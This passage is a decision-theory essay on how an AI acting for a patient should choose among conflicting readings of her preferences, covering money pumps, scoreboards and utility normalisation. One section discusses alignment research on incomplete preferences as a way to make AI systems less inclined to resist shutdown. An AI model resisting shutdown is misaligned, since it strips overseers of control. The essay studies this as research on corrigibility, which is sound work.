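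The AI could also average the readings because it doesn't know which one is right. If there is a fact about which reading is right, and the AI gives a probability of 0.05 to the Doubter and 0.95 to the Unconcerned woman, the home test has the highest expected value and is a good hedge. The AI can't justify the test this way if it has concluded that there is no such fact.

The two rules can disagree even if we admit every value of the benefit from 10 to 100. Suppose the home test causes a dread of 2 instead of 1.4. The scan is then better than the home test if the benefit is worth more than 12.5, and doing nothing is better than the home test if the benefit is worth less than about 16.7. At each value, at least one of these two options beats the home test, so E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality still permits it, because neither option beats it across the whole range. But a lottery with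 a 0.7 chance of the scan and a 0.3 chance of doing nothing is better than the home test at every value. If the AI may use such lotteries, maximality excludes the home test too. In general, the rules agree once the set includes all averages of its members and the AI can choose any lottery over its options.

### A bonus on an unknown option

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) considers a choice between two things that someone can't rank, perhaps because she feels a "tortured ambivalence" about them. Adding a small bonus to either wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose a coin toss decided which thing went in which of two boxes, and one box also contains a dollar. She knows which box has the dollar but not which thing is in it. Hare thinks she should take the box with the dollar.

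We can build the same case for Ana. A clerk tosses a coin to decide which of two envelopes, left or right, gets a booking for the scan, and puts a blank form in the other. The AI has to submit one envelope without opening it. The left envelope also contains a small gift worth 0.5 to Ana on every reading.

| | Doubter and Procrastinator | Unconcerned |
|---|---|---|
| Left envelope, with the gift | 9 | 0 |
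| Right envelope | 8.5 | −0.5 |

The left envelope is better by 0.5 on every reading, so Ana determinately prefers it, and both maximality and E-admissibility require the AI to submit it. But the preference would disappear if the AI looked inside. If the scan is on the left, the scan plus the gift is worth −0.5 on the Unconcerned reading, so it isn't determinately better than doing nothing. If the scan is on the right, doing nothing plus the gift is worth 0.5, less than the scan's 17 on the Doubter reading. The AI knows that, whichever way the coin fell, a fully informed adviser could submit either envelope.

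One could argue that it may therefore submit either envelope now, because ignorance of a coin toss should not create an obligation that learning the result would remove, whichever way the coin landed. Miriam Schoenfield, in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity* (2014), used this kind of reasoning against theories that require an agent to choose an option when all the functions in a set agree on it. Williams admits that her argument, if correct, would refute his own model.

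The argument is more convincing for incomparable options than for indeterminate preferences. If a woman determinately has no preference between two careers, each utility function in the set is only one way she might come to rank them, and she can ask why she should follow what a more decided person would choose. But each reading of Ana is an account of what she already wants. On every reading, the envelopes are an ordinary gamble and the AI simply doesn't know how the coin landed, so it should take the gift.

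### Choosing arbitrarily for someone else

Alpha has to make some choice about her own life, and she makes it arbitrarily. On Williams's stronger account of making up one's mind, she comes to believe what she has decided, so the judgement that guides her afterwards is her own. But if the AI makes up its mind that Ana is the Doubter, it forms a judgement about her that she hasn't made, and she is the one who has to go through the scan.

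Immunity from neutral criticism protects the AI less than it protects Alpha. Ana has to rely on the Unconcerned reading to say that the AI should have done nothing, but she can complain about who made the decision, or how, without relying on any reading. A patient whose surgeon tossed a coin to choose between two equally defensible operations may have no complaint about the operation but still object to how the surgeon chose it. And if unreliable judgement is a fault that only necessity excuses, as Williams thinks, the AI has no excuse while Ana can choose for herself.

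Sometimes she can't. Suppose she is unconscious and the last appointment for the scan is tonight. Whatever the AI does, it will follow some readings and go against others, since doing nothing is best only on the Unconcerned reading. An arbitrary choice is easier to defend here, because no available method would match what she wants any better.

Caprice would still leave too much freedom to whoever runs the AI. A hospital that earns a fee for each scan could have its AI follow the Doubter reading for every patient like Ana. Caprice would permit every booking, because each would be best on an admissible reading, even though the hospital picked that reading for profit. This danger is smaller when people choose for themselves. Randomize would prevent the abuse if the hospital couldn't set the weights, an advantage it has for an AI but not for Alpha. But if two patients exactly like Ana arrived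 on the same night, the AI might scan only one of them.

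## Making a series of choices when the interpretations disagree

Suppose the AI has booked the nearer scan for Ana, then cancels it on Monday. Caprice allows this because it permits any option that is best on at least one reading, and doing nothing is best on the Unconcerned reading. The hospital gives the appointment to someone else. On Tuesday the hospital offers the same scan at the distant site, where the journey lowers the scan's value to Ana by a further 2, and the AI books it. Caprice allows this too, because the scan is still better than doing nothing on the other two readings.

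| Plan | Doubter and Procrastinator | Unconcerned |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the booking | 17 | −1 |
| Cancel and do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Cancel, then rebook | 15 | −3 |

Each step is permissible, but Ana ends up 2 units worse off on every reading than if the AI had left the booking alone. Cancelling and then rebooking is therefore *dominated*, meaning that another available plan is better on every admissible reading. The AI learned nothing about Ana between the two steps, and they are not both right on any reading. Rebooking would have been a sensible correction if the AI had learned on Monday night that Ana was not the Unconcerned woman.

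Choosing at random makes such losses common. If the AI gives the three readings equal weight and picks afresh each day, it has a one-third chance of cancelling and then a two-thirds chance of rebooking, so it will carry out the dominated plan in two cases out of nine.

### The money pump

A *money pump* is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what she could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses such offers to argue that rational preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options, a rational person prefers one or is indifferent between them. His simplest case has the same structure as Ana's. Someone who holds A can keep it or give it up for a choice between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. She prefers A to A−, but can't rank B against either. If she gives up A and then picks A−, she ends up with something worse than the A she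 could have kept.

She might pick B instead, so an exploiter can't count on making money from her. Gustafsson still argues that giving up A is irrational. Giving up A and then taking A− is an irrational sequence, and he thinks an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice. Taking A− is not irrational, because by then A is gone and she doesn't prefer B to A−, so the irrational choice must be giving up A. Whether that choice is rational can't depend on what she does afterwards, so it is irrational even if she then picks B.

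This result is strange. Ana's AI may cancel if the hospital won't offer the distant site on Tuesday. But if it knows on Monday that the offer is coming, it must not cancel, even though it could cancel and then turn the offer down. On the Unconcerned reading, Ana would have to go through a scan she doesn't want because the hospital was about to offer her a worse one.

Gustafsson then shows that an agent who takes this precaution is open to a pump that forces it to pay. Here is a version for Ana, with fees in her units of utility. She has the nearer scan booked, and the AI hears in advance that the hospital will make these offers in order, stopping as soon as it accepts one:

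| Offer | Doubter and Procrastinator | Unconcerned |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay 1 to confirm the scan | 16 | −2 |
| 2. Pay 2 to confirm the scan | 15 | −3 |
| 3. Cancel free of charge | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Pay 0.5 to cancel | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Refuse all four and have the scan | 17 | −1 |

The AI reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where it could either pay 0.5 to cancel the scan or keep it, since the two are unranked. If it refuses the third offer, it might end up paying 0.5 for a cancellation that the third offer provides for free, and neither possible outcome is determinately better than the free cancellation. The precaution therefore requires it to accept the third offer. This makes the second offer a choice between a scan with a fee of 2 and no scan, and the AI could choose either. If it refuses the first offer, it might then pay 2 for the scan instead of 1, and again neither possible outcome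 is determinately better than accepting. So the AI accepts the first offer and pays 1 to confirm a scan that it could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

Gustafsson needs several assumptions to rule out the reply that the AI should refuse every offer. The most important is *decision-tree separability*, which says that a choice should depend only on the options still open, not on those the agent has passed up. He regards a lost option as a sunk cost. He also assumes that if preferences would force a person to act irrationally in even one possible situation, however unlikely, they are irrational in every situation. That may be reasonable in a theory of rationality, but an engineer will also want to know how often such offers occur in practice.

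The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a counterexample to the claim that an irrational sequence of choices must contain an irrational choice. He imagined someone undecided between two complete rankings, one with B at the top and one with B at the bottom, both of which put A above A−. Swapping A for B is right on the first ranking and swapping B for A− is right on the second, but making both swaps is wrong on either ranking because it replaces A with A−. Ana's case is almost the same. Gustafsson answers that a ban on the whole sequence is useless, because the person can't use it to decide what to do at any given moment. But the AI could use it to decide what to do on Tuesday, if it may take Monday's cancellation into account. Gustafsson would say that the AI is then treating rebooking as a mistake in itself, so the sequence does contain an irrational choice. This reply saves his claim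 about sequences only by giving up separability.

His conclusion also doesn't apply directly to Ana. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), Gustafsson distinguishes incomplete preferences from indeterminate ones, and Ana's are complete under every interpretation. If the money pump shows that anyone is irrational, it is the AI, because of how it chooses between the interpretations.

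### Elga's two bets

A set of interpretations can also lead an agent to refuse a certain gain. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues this about belief. Suppose your evidence about whether it will rain tomorrow is so poor that you give it no single probability, only a range from 10 to 80 per cent. Someone tells you that she will offer you two bets, one straight after the other:

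- Bet A loses you $10 if it rains and wins you $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins you $15 if it rains and loses you $10 if it doesn't.

If you take both bets, you gain $5 whatever the weather. Bet A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60 per cent, and Bet B if it is above 40 per cent. Your range for the chance of rain runs from below 40 per cent to above 60 per cent, so a permissive rule lets you refuse Bet A and then Bet B. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would refuse both, since she knows about both bets from the start and her opinion about the rain doesn't change between the two offers. Levi accepted that his own theory could allow it.

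You could avoid the problem with a stricter rule, such as betting as if the chance of rain were 45 per cent, the middle of the range. You would then take both bets. Elga objects that if your evidence is too poor to justify a precise probability, it is also too poor to justify precise betting odds. The same objection applies in Ana's case. An AI that valued the benefit at 55, halfway between 10 and 100, would value the scan at 8 and never cancel it. It would avoid the loss by attributing to her a preference that is in none of the three readings.

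Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that his assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also rejects Elga's conclusion. Elga admits he has no further argument against someone who insists that refusing both bets is rational. But whatever we decide about rationality, an AI acting for Ana has a clear reason not to pass up something that is better for her on every interpretation.

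### Planning ahead

The most natural remedy is to compare whole plans before the first choice. A contributor to the forum discussion *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* describes the procedure: you consider every possible outcome of the series of offers, rule out those where you lose something and gain nothing, choose one of the rest, and stick to the plan that leads to it. On Monday, Ana's AI would list the three plans in the first table and rule out the third. It could then keep the booking or cancel it, but if it cancelled, it would turn down the distant site on Tuesday.

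The AI also has to stick to the plan. If it reconsiders on Tuesday using only the options still open, rebooking is permissible again. The same is true of Elga's bets. Someone who expects to refuse Bet B whatever she does first can't secure the $5 by taking Bet A, because she would end up with Bet A alone. She has to adopt a plan for both bets and carry it out. People find this hard, but a program can store a plan and follow it.

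A more serious difficulty is that Ana's AI has no plan for Tuesday's offer if the offer comes as a surprise. Williams points out that the offers a person will face can depend on almost anything, so a complete plan would have to cover even remote possibilities, such as a vote at the United Nations. Only an imaginary "hyperplanner" could make such a plan, and he thinks a theory of choice should give advice that limited agents can follow.

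### Remembering what it passed up

The AI could instead keep a list of the options it has turned down, and refuse anything determinately worse than one of them. This doesn't require any foresight. When it cancels the nearer scan on Monday, it adds that scan to the list. On Tuesday it finds that the distant scan is worse than the nearer one on every interpretation, so it refuses the distant scan.

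This simple version sometimes goes wrong. Suppose that on Monday night new research raises the scan's chance of helping from 0.2 to 0.6. The distant scan is now worth 55 on the Doubter and Procrastinator readings and 1 on the Unconcerned reading, so Ana determinately prefers it to doing nothing. But the nearer scan would have been worth 57 and 3, so the rule forbids the AI to book the distant one. The AI would then refuse Ana the best remaining option because a better one was available earlier. The rule should therefore apply only when the remaining options are unranked, so that it never excludes one that is determinately best.

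The list also has to record combinations of options. Someone who has refused Bet A and remembers only that bet has no reason to take Bet B, because ending up with nothing isn't determinately worse than having Bet A alone. To have a reason, she has to remember that she could have had both bets.

### Williams's scoreboard

Williams found the same problem in the case of Alpha, the woman in the Cabinet. Suppose she invests, and the broker then offers to cancel the contract for half her money back. Accepting is best on the sharpening where she isn't Omega. But if she accepts, she will have wasted half her money and will be 5 units worse off on both sharpenings than if she had refused to invest.

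His solution is a scoreboard that tracks which sharpenings are still live, starting with all of them. Each time Alpha acts, she removes the sharpenings on which that act wasn't best, and her next act must be best on one that remains. For Ana, Monday's cancellation removes the Doubter and the Procrastinator, which leaves only the Unconcerned reading. Rebooking isn't best on that reading, so the AI refuses to rebook on Tuesday. If the AI picks at random, it recalculates the chances from the remaining readings, and the chance of cancelling and then rebooking falls from two-ninths to zero.

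The scoreboard can be understood in two ways. On the first, the AI still regards Ana's attitude as indeterminate and uses the scoreboard only to keep its actions consistent. On the second, which Williams calls *mind-making*, the AI comes to believe that Ana is the Unconcerned woman. Its only evidence is its own behaviour. It assumes that it acts rationally, sees that it cancelled the scan, and infers that cancelling was rational.

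Williams considered this second version because of a puzzle that Elga put to him. Suppose somebody offers Ana a gift worth 0.5 if the AI waits until tomorrow to decide about the scan. Waiting does no harm and keeps both options open, so the AI should obviously wait. But it knows that tomorrow it will pick at random, with a two-thirds chance of keeping the scan. On the Doubter reading, waiting is worth about 11.8, less than the 17 from settling on the scan now. On the Unconcerned reading, it is worth about −0.2, less than the 0 from cancelling now. Waiting isn't the best option on any reading, so the AI can't wait under Caprice.

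The calculation changes if each reading includes the prediction that the AI will do what is best on that reading. Waiting is then worth 17.5 on the Doubter reading and 0.5 on the Unconcerned one, and is the best option on both. Mind-making supports this prediction, because an agent who expects to be rational will expect, on each sharpening, to do what is rational on that sharpening. Williams is attracted to this but admits that it is controversial. He also offers an alternative that doesn't change the agent's beliefs. Each sharpening recommends a complete plan, and the agent may take any step that fits the plan of a live sharpening, which here means waiting first, since all the plans begin that way.

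Bookkeeping is the better choice for Ana's AI. If the AI convinced itself that Ana didn't care much about her health, it might tell her doctor so, or rely on that belief when choosing her insurance. A separate record can't affect other decisions like these, and the AI can clear it without changing its mind about her.

### Moss's objection

All these remedies make the right choice depend on the past. Moss (2015), in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, objects to Williams's theory and defends theories on which only your present state determines what you should do now. She thinks we should treat someone torn between two interpretations of a decision as we treat someone torn between two values that can't be measured against each other.

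Suppose two AIs serve two women exactly like Ana. On Tuesday, both AIs consider the same readings and can book the same distant scan. The first cancelled a nearer appointment on Monday, while the second never had one to cancel. Under the scoreboard, only the second may book the scan, although it would do both women the same good or harm. On a theory like Moss's, both may book it. The comparison with conflicting values supports Moss. A woman torn between caring for her mother and taking a job abroad may decide to stay, and a month later decide to go. She has lost a month, but we wouldn't usually call her irrational if both decisions were reasonable when she made them.

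This objection is persuasive as a claim about rationality, and Gustafsson's separability rests on a similar idea, though he uses it to argue that incomplete preferences are irrational. The objection matters less for an AI that works for somebody else. The woman who changes her mind about the job suffers from her own indecision, whereas Ana makes a longer journey because of the AI's choices. She can object to its combined choices on Monday and Tuesday without relying on any particular interpretation of her preferences, because those choices are wasteful under every interpretation. That is a good reason to give the AI a memory, even if Moss is right about rationality, but only as much memory as it needs to prevent such waste.

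### Do incomplete preferences complete themselves?

Alignment researchers have debated similar sequences of choices to work out what preferences an advanced AI would have. Many had assumed that it would maximise a utility function, because otherwise it would keep losing things it wanted. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem proves this. Representation theorems such as Savage's don't show that an agent who violates their axioms will lose anything. That claim comes from money-pump arguments, which rely on substantive assumptions, and Thornley thinks a crucial one, separability, is probably false of advanced AI. An agent can avoid such losses by refusing options worse than ones it has already turned down.

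Thornley also proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems easier to shut down, roughly because an AI with no preference between shutting down now and shutting down later has less reason to resist. In response, John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in the post *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such preferences tend not to last. Four years earlier, Wentworth had written that there was nothing wrong with an agent that wouldn't trade mushroom pizza for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom. In the 2023 post he withdrew that claim, crediting a colleague called Nate with a counterargument.

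In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can get stuck with mushroom, although both would rather have pepperoni. They would do better to sign a contract in which each gives up that veto. If the two swaps don't come up equally often, they can decide at random whether each man gives up his veto, with the chances set so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The contract then only replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni ones. Once both men have given up these vetoes, the pair has a complete ranking.

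Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences *strongly incomplete* if it prefers one option to another and can't rank some third option against either. They claim that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences can always improve its results by committing to more complete ones, and that preferences that aren't strongly incomplete already fit a utility function. Ana's determinate preferences are strongly incomplete, because they rank the nearer scan above the distant one but don't rank doing nothing against either.

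Their claim is right about an AI that refuses every swap between unranked options. Suppose Ana has a booking at the distant site, and the hospital offers to cancel it and says it will then offer a nearer appointment. The AI refuses to cancel, which leaves her 2 units worse off on every interpretation than she needed to be. But an AI that plans ahead would see that cancelling and then booking the nearer scan is determinately better than keeping the distant booking. It could take both steps without ranking the scan against staying at home.

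Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch. They acknowledge that John and David ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. This is odd for a single agent, though it might describe a designer who sets an agent's preferences in advance. They also assume that the two men expect the same offers, since otherwise they might not agree on the chances. Sami Petersen took Thornley's side in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), which sets out a formal rule for choosing among plans. The paper proves that an agent with incomplete preferences who follows the rule will not carry out a dominated plan. Such a rule could make the agent behave, over time, as if its preferences were complete, but Petersen argued that this effect is limited.

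There is a mathematical reason to expect this kind of effect. If an AI can choose any lottery over a finite number of complete policies, every undominated policy has the highest expected value on some weighted average of the readings. For example, an AI that always cancels Ana's scan and leaves it cancelled behaves as if the Doubter and the Procrastinator together had a weight below 1/18. So Thornley is right that the AI can avoid losses without complete preferences, but an observer could often describe it as maximising a single utility function. That function would describe the AI's policy rather than Ana's preferences, and many other policies with quite different weights would avoid losses equally well.

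### How one reading takes over

A rule that depends on past choices can therefore commit the AI to one reading of a person without any evidence for it. With only three readings of Ana, this can happen in one step. After the AI cancels the scan, the scoreboard contains only the Unconcerned reading. If the AI never clears the scoreboard, that one arbitrary choice will make it turn down every later test with a dread of 3 and a chance of helping below 0.3, perhaps for the rest of her life.

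With more readings, the change is slower and harder to notice. Suppose the admissible readings put the benefit at every value from 10 to 100. Over several years the doctor offers three tests, each with a 0.2 chance of helping, and the AI makes an arbitrary choice about each:

| Test | Worth booking if the benefit exceeds | AI's choice | Values still live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread 11 | 55 | Declines | 10 to 55 |
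| Dread 6 | 30 | Declines | 10 to 30 |
| Dread 4 | 20 | Books | 20 to 30 |

The AI now acts as if it knew that the benefit was worth between 20 and 30 to Ana. If the doctor offers a fourth test with a dread of 7, the AI has to decline, because the test would be worth booking only if the benefit exceeded 35. If it had booked the first test, it would have had to book this one too. Its log would show consistent decisions, and a later system trained on that log might treat them as evidence of what she wants.

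Williams uses a case about colour to show how strongly earlier choices can bind later ones. Someone judges 99 patches that run from nearly red to nearly orange, and there are 100 equally good places to draw the line. If she saw the 91st patch first, she would have a 9 per cent chance of calling it red under Randomize. If she has already called the first 90 red, the chance is 90 per cent. She is unlikely to get that far without calling some patch orange, so her overall chance of calling the 91st patch red is still 9 per cent. But anyone who looked only at her latest judgement would badly misread how she sees the patch. If an AI picks readings deliberately, as Caprice allows, the overall chances aren't fixed in this way, because whoever controls its early choices can steer the later ones.

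An engineer can detect the problem by rerunning the AI's current decision in a copy that has the same evidence about Ana but no record of the AI's past choices. If the copy is allowed to book the fourth test and the original isn't, the difference comes from those past choices. For each decision, the AI should also log which readings favoured the option it took, and whether it chose arbitrarily, followed a determinate preference or was bound by an earlier choice. The log will then show if the range of values it hasn't ruled out shrinks over a period in which it learned nothing about Ana.

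The simplest way to keep the choice revisable is to restore all the readings once a matter is closed. Monday's cancellation would then stop the AI from rebooking the same scan at a worse site, but would not affect next year's tests. However, separate decisions can also add up to a loss. Suppose the AI declines the scan this year, restores all the readings, and next year books another test with the same chance of helping and a dread of 10. Together these choices are worth 10 on the Doubter reading and −8 on the Unconcerned one. Booking the scan and declining the later test would have been worth 17 and −1, which is 7 more on every reading.

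A rule that ignores earlier tests when considering a new one can't avoid every loss of this kind. An engineer has to decide how much loss to accept to avoid ruling out readings. A reasonable policy is to make earlier choices binding only within one course of treatment, where the AI can foresee most of the offers and calculate the loss. Even there, any new evidence about what Ana wants should override those choices. The AI should keep a record of the readings it excluded, and if she asks why it turned down a test, it should tell her that it was following its own earlier choice, which was arbitrary.

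## Combining the interpretations into one ranking

Ana's AI needs rules about its past choices because it has no single ranking of her options. It could build one in advance by giving each reading a weight and adding up each option's weighted utilities. If each reading has a weight of one third, the scan scores 11, the home test 7 and doing nothing 0, so the AI books the scan.

This ranking is complete and transitive, so it settles every choice and protects the AI from money pumps. The AI would keep Monday's booking and refuse to pay a fee to confirm it, and it would not need to remember the options it had turned down. Stuart Armstrong's similar research agenda would have an AI infer one person's preferences and combine them into a single utility function, according to the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*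 (2019).

### The case for a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a society's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. If we replace the members of a society with readings of one person, the conditions are:

1. Each reading ranks gambles by their expected utility.
2. The combined ranking does the same.
3. They all use the same probabilities.
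4. If two gambles are equally good on every reading, they are equally good in the combined ranking.

We can see why the result holds for Ana by describing each gamble with three numbers, its expected utilities on the three readings. By the fourth condition, a gamble's combined value depends only on these numbers. By the second condition, an even chance of two gambles has a combined value halfway between theirs, and other mixtures are likewise averaged by probability. Only a weighted sum of the three numbers, perhaps plus a constant, has both properties. Some weights could be negative, but we can choose weights that aren't if the combined ranking also follows every determinate preference.

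*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that if a combined ranking respects agreement among the interpretations to within some tolerance, its utility function differs from a weighted sum of their utility functions by at most half that tolerance.

The AI meets the third condition by using its own probability estimates with every reading's utilities. If it instead used the beliefs each reading attributes to Ana, the readings would all favour turning down the scan, but for conflicting reasons. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) cites Broome for the general difficulty that when people disagree about probabilities, their combined preferences can't be both coherent and faithful to everything they agree on.

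Harsanyi's theorem gives only limited support for a weighted sum, because its second condition assumes that the combined ranking is complete. If we drop completeness but keep the respect for agreement, we can get a set of weighted sums instead of one. Determinate preference is an example, since Ana determinately prefers x to y exactly when every weighted sum without negative weights ranks x higher. Someone who doubts that the AI needs a complete ranking can therefore accept the theorem and use only determinate preference.

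Harsanyi used his theorem to defend utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not connected the utilities in his theorem with well-being (Greaves 2017, *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*). This objection matters less for Ana's AI, which aims at her preferences and not her well-being. But the theorem also doesn't determine the weights, and the AI can't rank her options without them.

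### No neutral scale

Multiplying all the Unconcerned reading's utilities by a positive number leaves its predictions unchanged, but it can change the combined ranking. Here are the results with a weight of one third for each reading:

| Unconcerned utilities multiplied by | Scan | Home test | Nothing | Worth of the benefit, in units of dread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 70 |
| 40 | −2 | 4.4 | 0 | 14.3 |
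| 200 | −55.3 | −6.3 | 0 | 10.9 |

The scan ranks first if the multiplier is below 16, the home test ranks first between 16 and 106, and doing nothing ranks first above 106. No choice Ana makes could be evidence for one multiplier over another.

The last column gives the value that one person with the AI's beliefs would have to place on the benefit to rank the options the same way. That value lies between 10 and 100 whatever multiplier and weights we use. Choosing the multiplier and weights therefore amounts to choosing how much dread the benefit is worth to Ana, which is what the readings disagree about.

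The multiplier depends on what we hold fixed across the readings. We have measured dread in the same units on every reading, which gives a multiplier of 1. We could instead have given the benefit a value of 100 on every reading. The Unconcerned woman would then mind each unit of dread ten times as much as the Doubter does, and the multiplier would be 10. The best reason for using dread is that it is a feeling, and Ana feels the same amount of it whichever reading we adopt. If desires should match feelings in strength, as Williams proposes, her aversion to dread should be equally strong on every reading. Someone who thinks that only choices fix the strength of a desire would reject this argument.

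Using dread as the common unit also gives extreme readings enormous influence. Suppose we add an extreme Doubter who makes the same choices as Ana, but values the benefit at a million and thinks tests are a hundred-thousandth as likely to help as they are. With equal weights for the four readings, the average value of the benefit rises to about 250,000, and the AI would book a test with a one in a thousand chance of helping and a dread of 100. Charity counts against this reading, but the AI's decisions would depend heavily on whether charity ruled it out completely.

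A commenter on Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests giving a dollar the same value on every utility function. They concede that this could go badly wrong for a function that hardly values dollars, and suggest using a small share of everything a person owns instead. Similarly, a broader mix of comforts and discomforts might be a safer unit for Ana than dread alone, but an engineer would still have to decide what to include.

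### Equalising the readings

Other methods set the multiplier by making some statistical feature of the utilities equal on every reading. The simplest equalises the *range*, the gap between the best and worst options. If doing nothing still scores 0, the scan scores 1 on the Doubter and Procrastinator readings and −1 on the Unconcerned reading. The home test scores about 0.62 on the first two and −0.2 on the third. The home test wins narrowly, with a total of about 1.05 against 1 for the scan.

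This table compares several methods, including the two common units already mentioned:

| What we make equal on every reading | Multiplier for the Unconcerned reading | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a unit of dread | 1 | Scan |
| Gap between the best option and a randomly picked reading's favourite | 8.5 | Scan |
| Value of the benefit | 10 | Scan |
| Gap between the average and the worst option | 15.3 | Scan |
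| Variance of the options' values | 16.2 | Home test |
| Gap between the best and the worst option | 17 | Home test |
| Gap between the best and the average option | 19.5 | Home test |

MacAskill and colleagues defend equal variance, mainly for cases of moral uncertainty, in which someone divides her confidence between moral theories and wants to choose the option with the highest expected value. They want theories in which she has equal confidence to have "equal say" in her decisions. A theory that values all options equally has no influence, so they measure a theory's influence by how far its values are from being all equal. With ordinary geometric distance, theories have equal influence exactly when their variances are equal. But other measures of distance support other methods, including equal ranges.

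Their other argument starts from voting power. They ask how much a tiny increase in someone's confidence in a theory would improve her decisions by that theory's standards, if she began with no idea how her confidence was divided among the theories. They prove that only equal variance makes this improvement the same for every theory.

MacAskill and colleagues reject equal ranges because of cases like Sophie's. Sophie has 99 per cent confidence in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If the theories have equal ranges, lying is as bad on the absolute theory as causing those ten billion lives of agony is on the utilitarian one, so she must tell the truth. This objection is strong because the range depends only on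 the extremes, and the absolute theory puts almost every option at one extreme or the other.

Armstrong preferred to equalise the gap between the best and the average option. If the average represents what a random policy would achieve, this gap measures how much good an agent could do by pursuing a given utility function. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), he came to doubt this method because a random policy includes options that no utility function favours and depends on how we count the options. He proposed comparing the best option with the expected result of picking a utility function at random and following it. For Ana, this is a two-thirds chance of the scan and a one-third chance of doing nothing, which gives the multiplier of 8.5.

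Under equal variance, the result for Ana depends on how we count the options. The home test wins because the multiplier, 16.2, is slightly above 16. If we count morning and afternoon scans at the hospital as separate options, the multiplier falls to about 15.3 and the scan wins. Equalising ranges avoids this problem. In *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, it is the only one of five methods to pass all four tests, one of which is that duplicate options should make no difference.

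But with equal ranges, options that the AI should never choose can affect which option it does choose. If we add the scan at the distant site, the lowest score on the Unconcerned reading falls from −1 to −3, while the range on the other readings stays at 17. The multiplier drops to about 5.7, and the nearer scan beats the home test. A hospital that earned a fee for each scan could therefore change the AI's choice by advertising a worse scan.

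### Fixing the scale across decisions

MacAskill and colleagues would set the scale once, for all the decisions a person might face. They show that any of these statistical methods can produce cycles if we recalculate the scale for each decision. Suppose we give every reading the same range, and three readings rank the options A above B above C, B above C above A, and C above A above B. With only two options, equal ranges give each reading the same influence, so the majority wins. The AI then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, which exposes it to the money pumps that a single ranking was supposed to prevent.

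To set the scale once, we need to know how likely Ana is to face each option. Suppose we scale the two interpretations to have equal variance across all the tests her doctor might offer, and suppose a test's chance of helping is independent of the dread it causes. The variance of 100*p* − *c* is then 10,000 Var(*p*) + Var(*c*), and the variance of 10*p* − *c* is 100 Var(*p*) + Var(*c*). The multiplier is the square root of the first variance divided by the second, which lies between 1 and 10, so the scan wins. If more frightening tests also tend to be more useful, the multiplier can exceed 10.

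MacAskill and colleagues admit that their method is hard to use, because people seldom know how one option compares with all the others they might have faced. They answer that they are describing what makes a choice correct, not giving people a procedure. That is reasonable in philosophy, but whoever builds Ana's AI needs a procedure. A different forecast of her future options could also change what the AI chooses today.

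### Voting and bargaining

The AI could avoid scales by taking a vote among the readings. The scan beats both the home test and doing nothing by two readings to one. But a vote ignores how much is at stake. The scan would still win if it were worth −1,000 on the Unconcerned reading and only slightly better than the home test on the others. Majority votes can also produce the same cycle as equal ranges.

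Bargaining takes some account of the stakes without needing a common scale. Each reading has an imaginary delegate who tries to get the best result by that reading's standards. In the mathematician John Nash's solution, the delegates choose the option that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get if they failed to agree. Multiplying one reading's utilities by 40 multiplies every product by 40, so the choice stays the same.

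The result depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. If the AI would then do nothing, the Unconcerned delegate can only lose by accepting either test, so Ana stays at home.

Suppose instead that a fair coin would decide between the scan and doing nothing, and that one delegate represents both the Doubter and the Procrastinator readings because they have the same utilities. The coin toss is worth 8.5 on those readings and −0.5 on the Unconcerned reading. The home test is worth 10.6 and −0.2, so both delegates gain from it, while neither the scan nor doing nothing benefits them both. This is a good argument for the home test, the compromise that E-admissibility forbids, at least against anyone who would otherwise toss a fair coin.

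If the Doubter and Procrastinator readings have separate delegates and a randomly picked delegate would decide, the chance of the scan rises to two thirds. That lottery is worth about 11.3 on those two readings, more than the home test. No single option is then better than this lottery for every delegate, although some lotteries between the scan and the home test are. So whether the delegates can settle on the home test depends on whether we count two readings or three.

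### Counting the readings

The same difficulty affects weighted sums. If we equalise the ranges and give every reading the same weight, the result depends on how many readings of each kind we list:

| Doubter-like readings | Unconcerned-like readings | Scan | Home test | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.29 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | −5 | −0.15 | 0 |

The scan wins in the first row, the home test in the second and doing nothing in the third. An engineer could easily lengthen the list without learning anything about Ana, for example by dividing the Doubter into a woman who distrusts her doctor, one who distrusts statistics and one who thinks she is unlucky.

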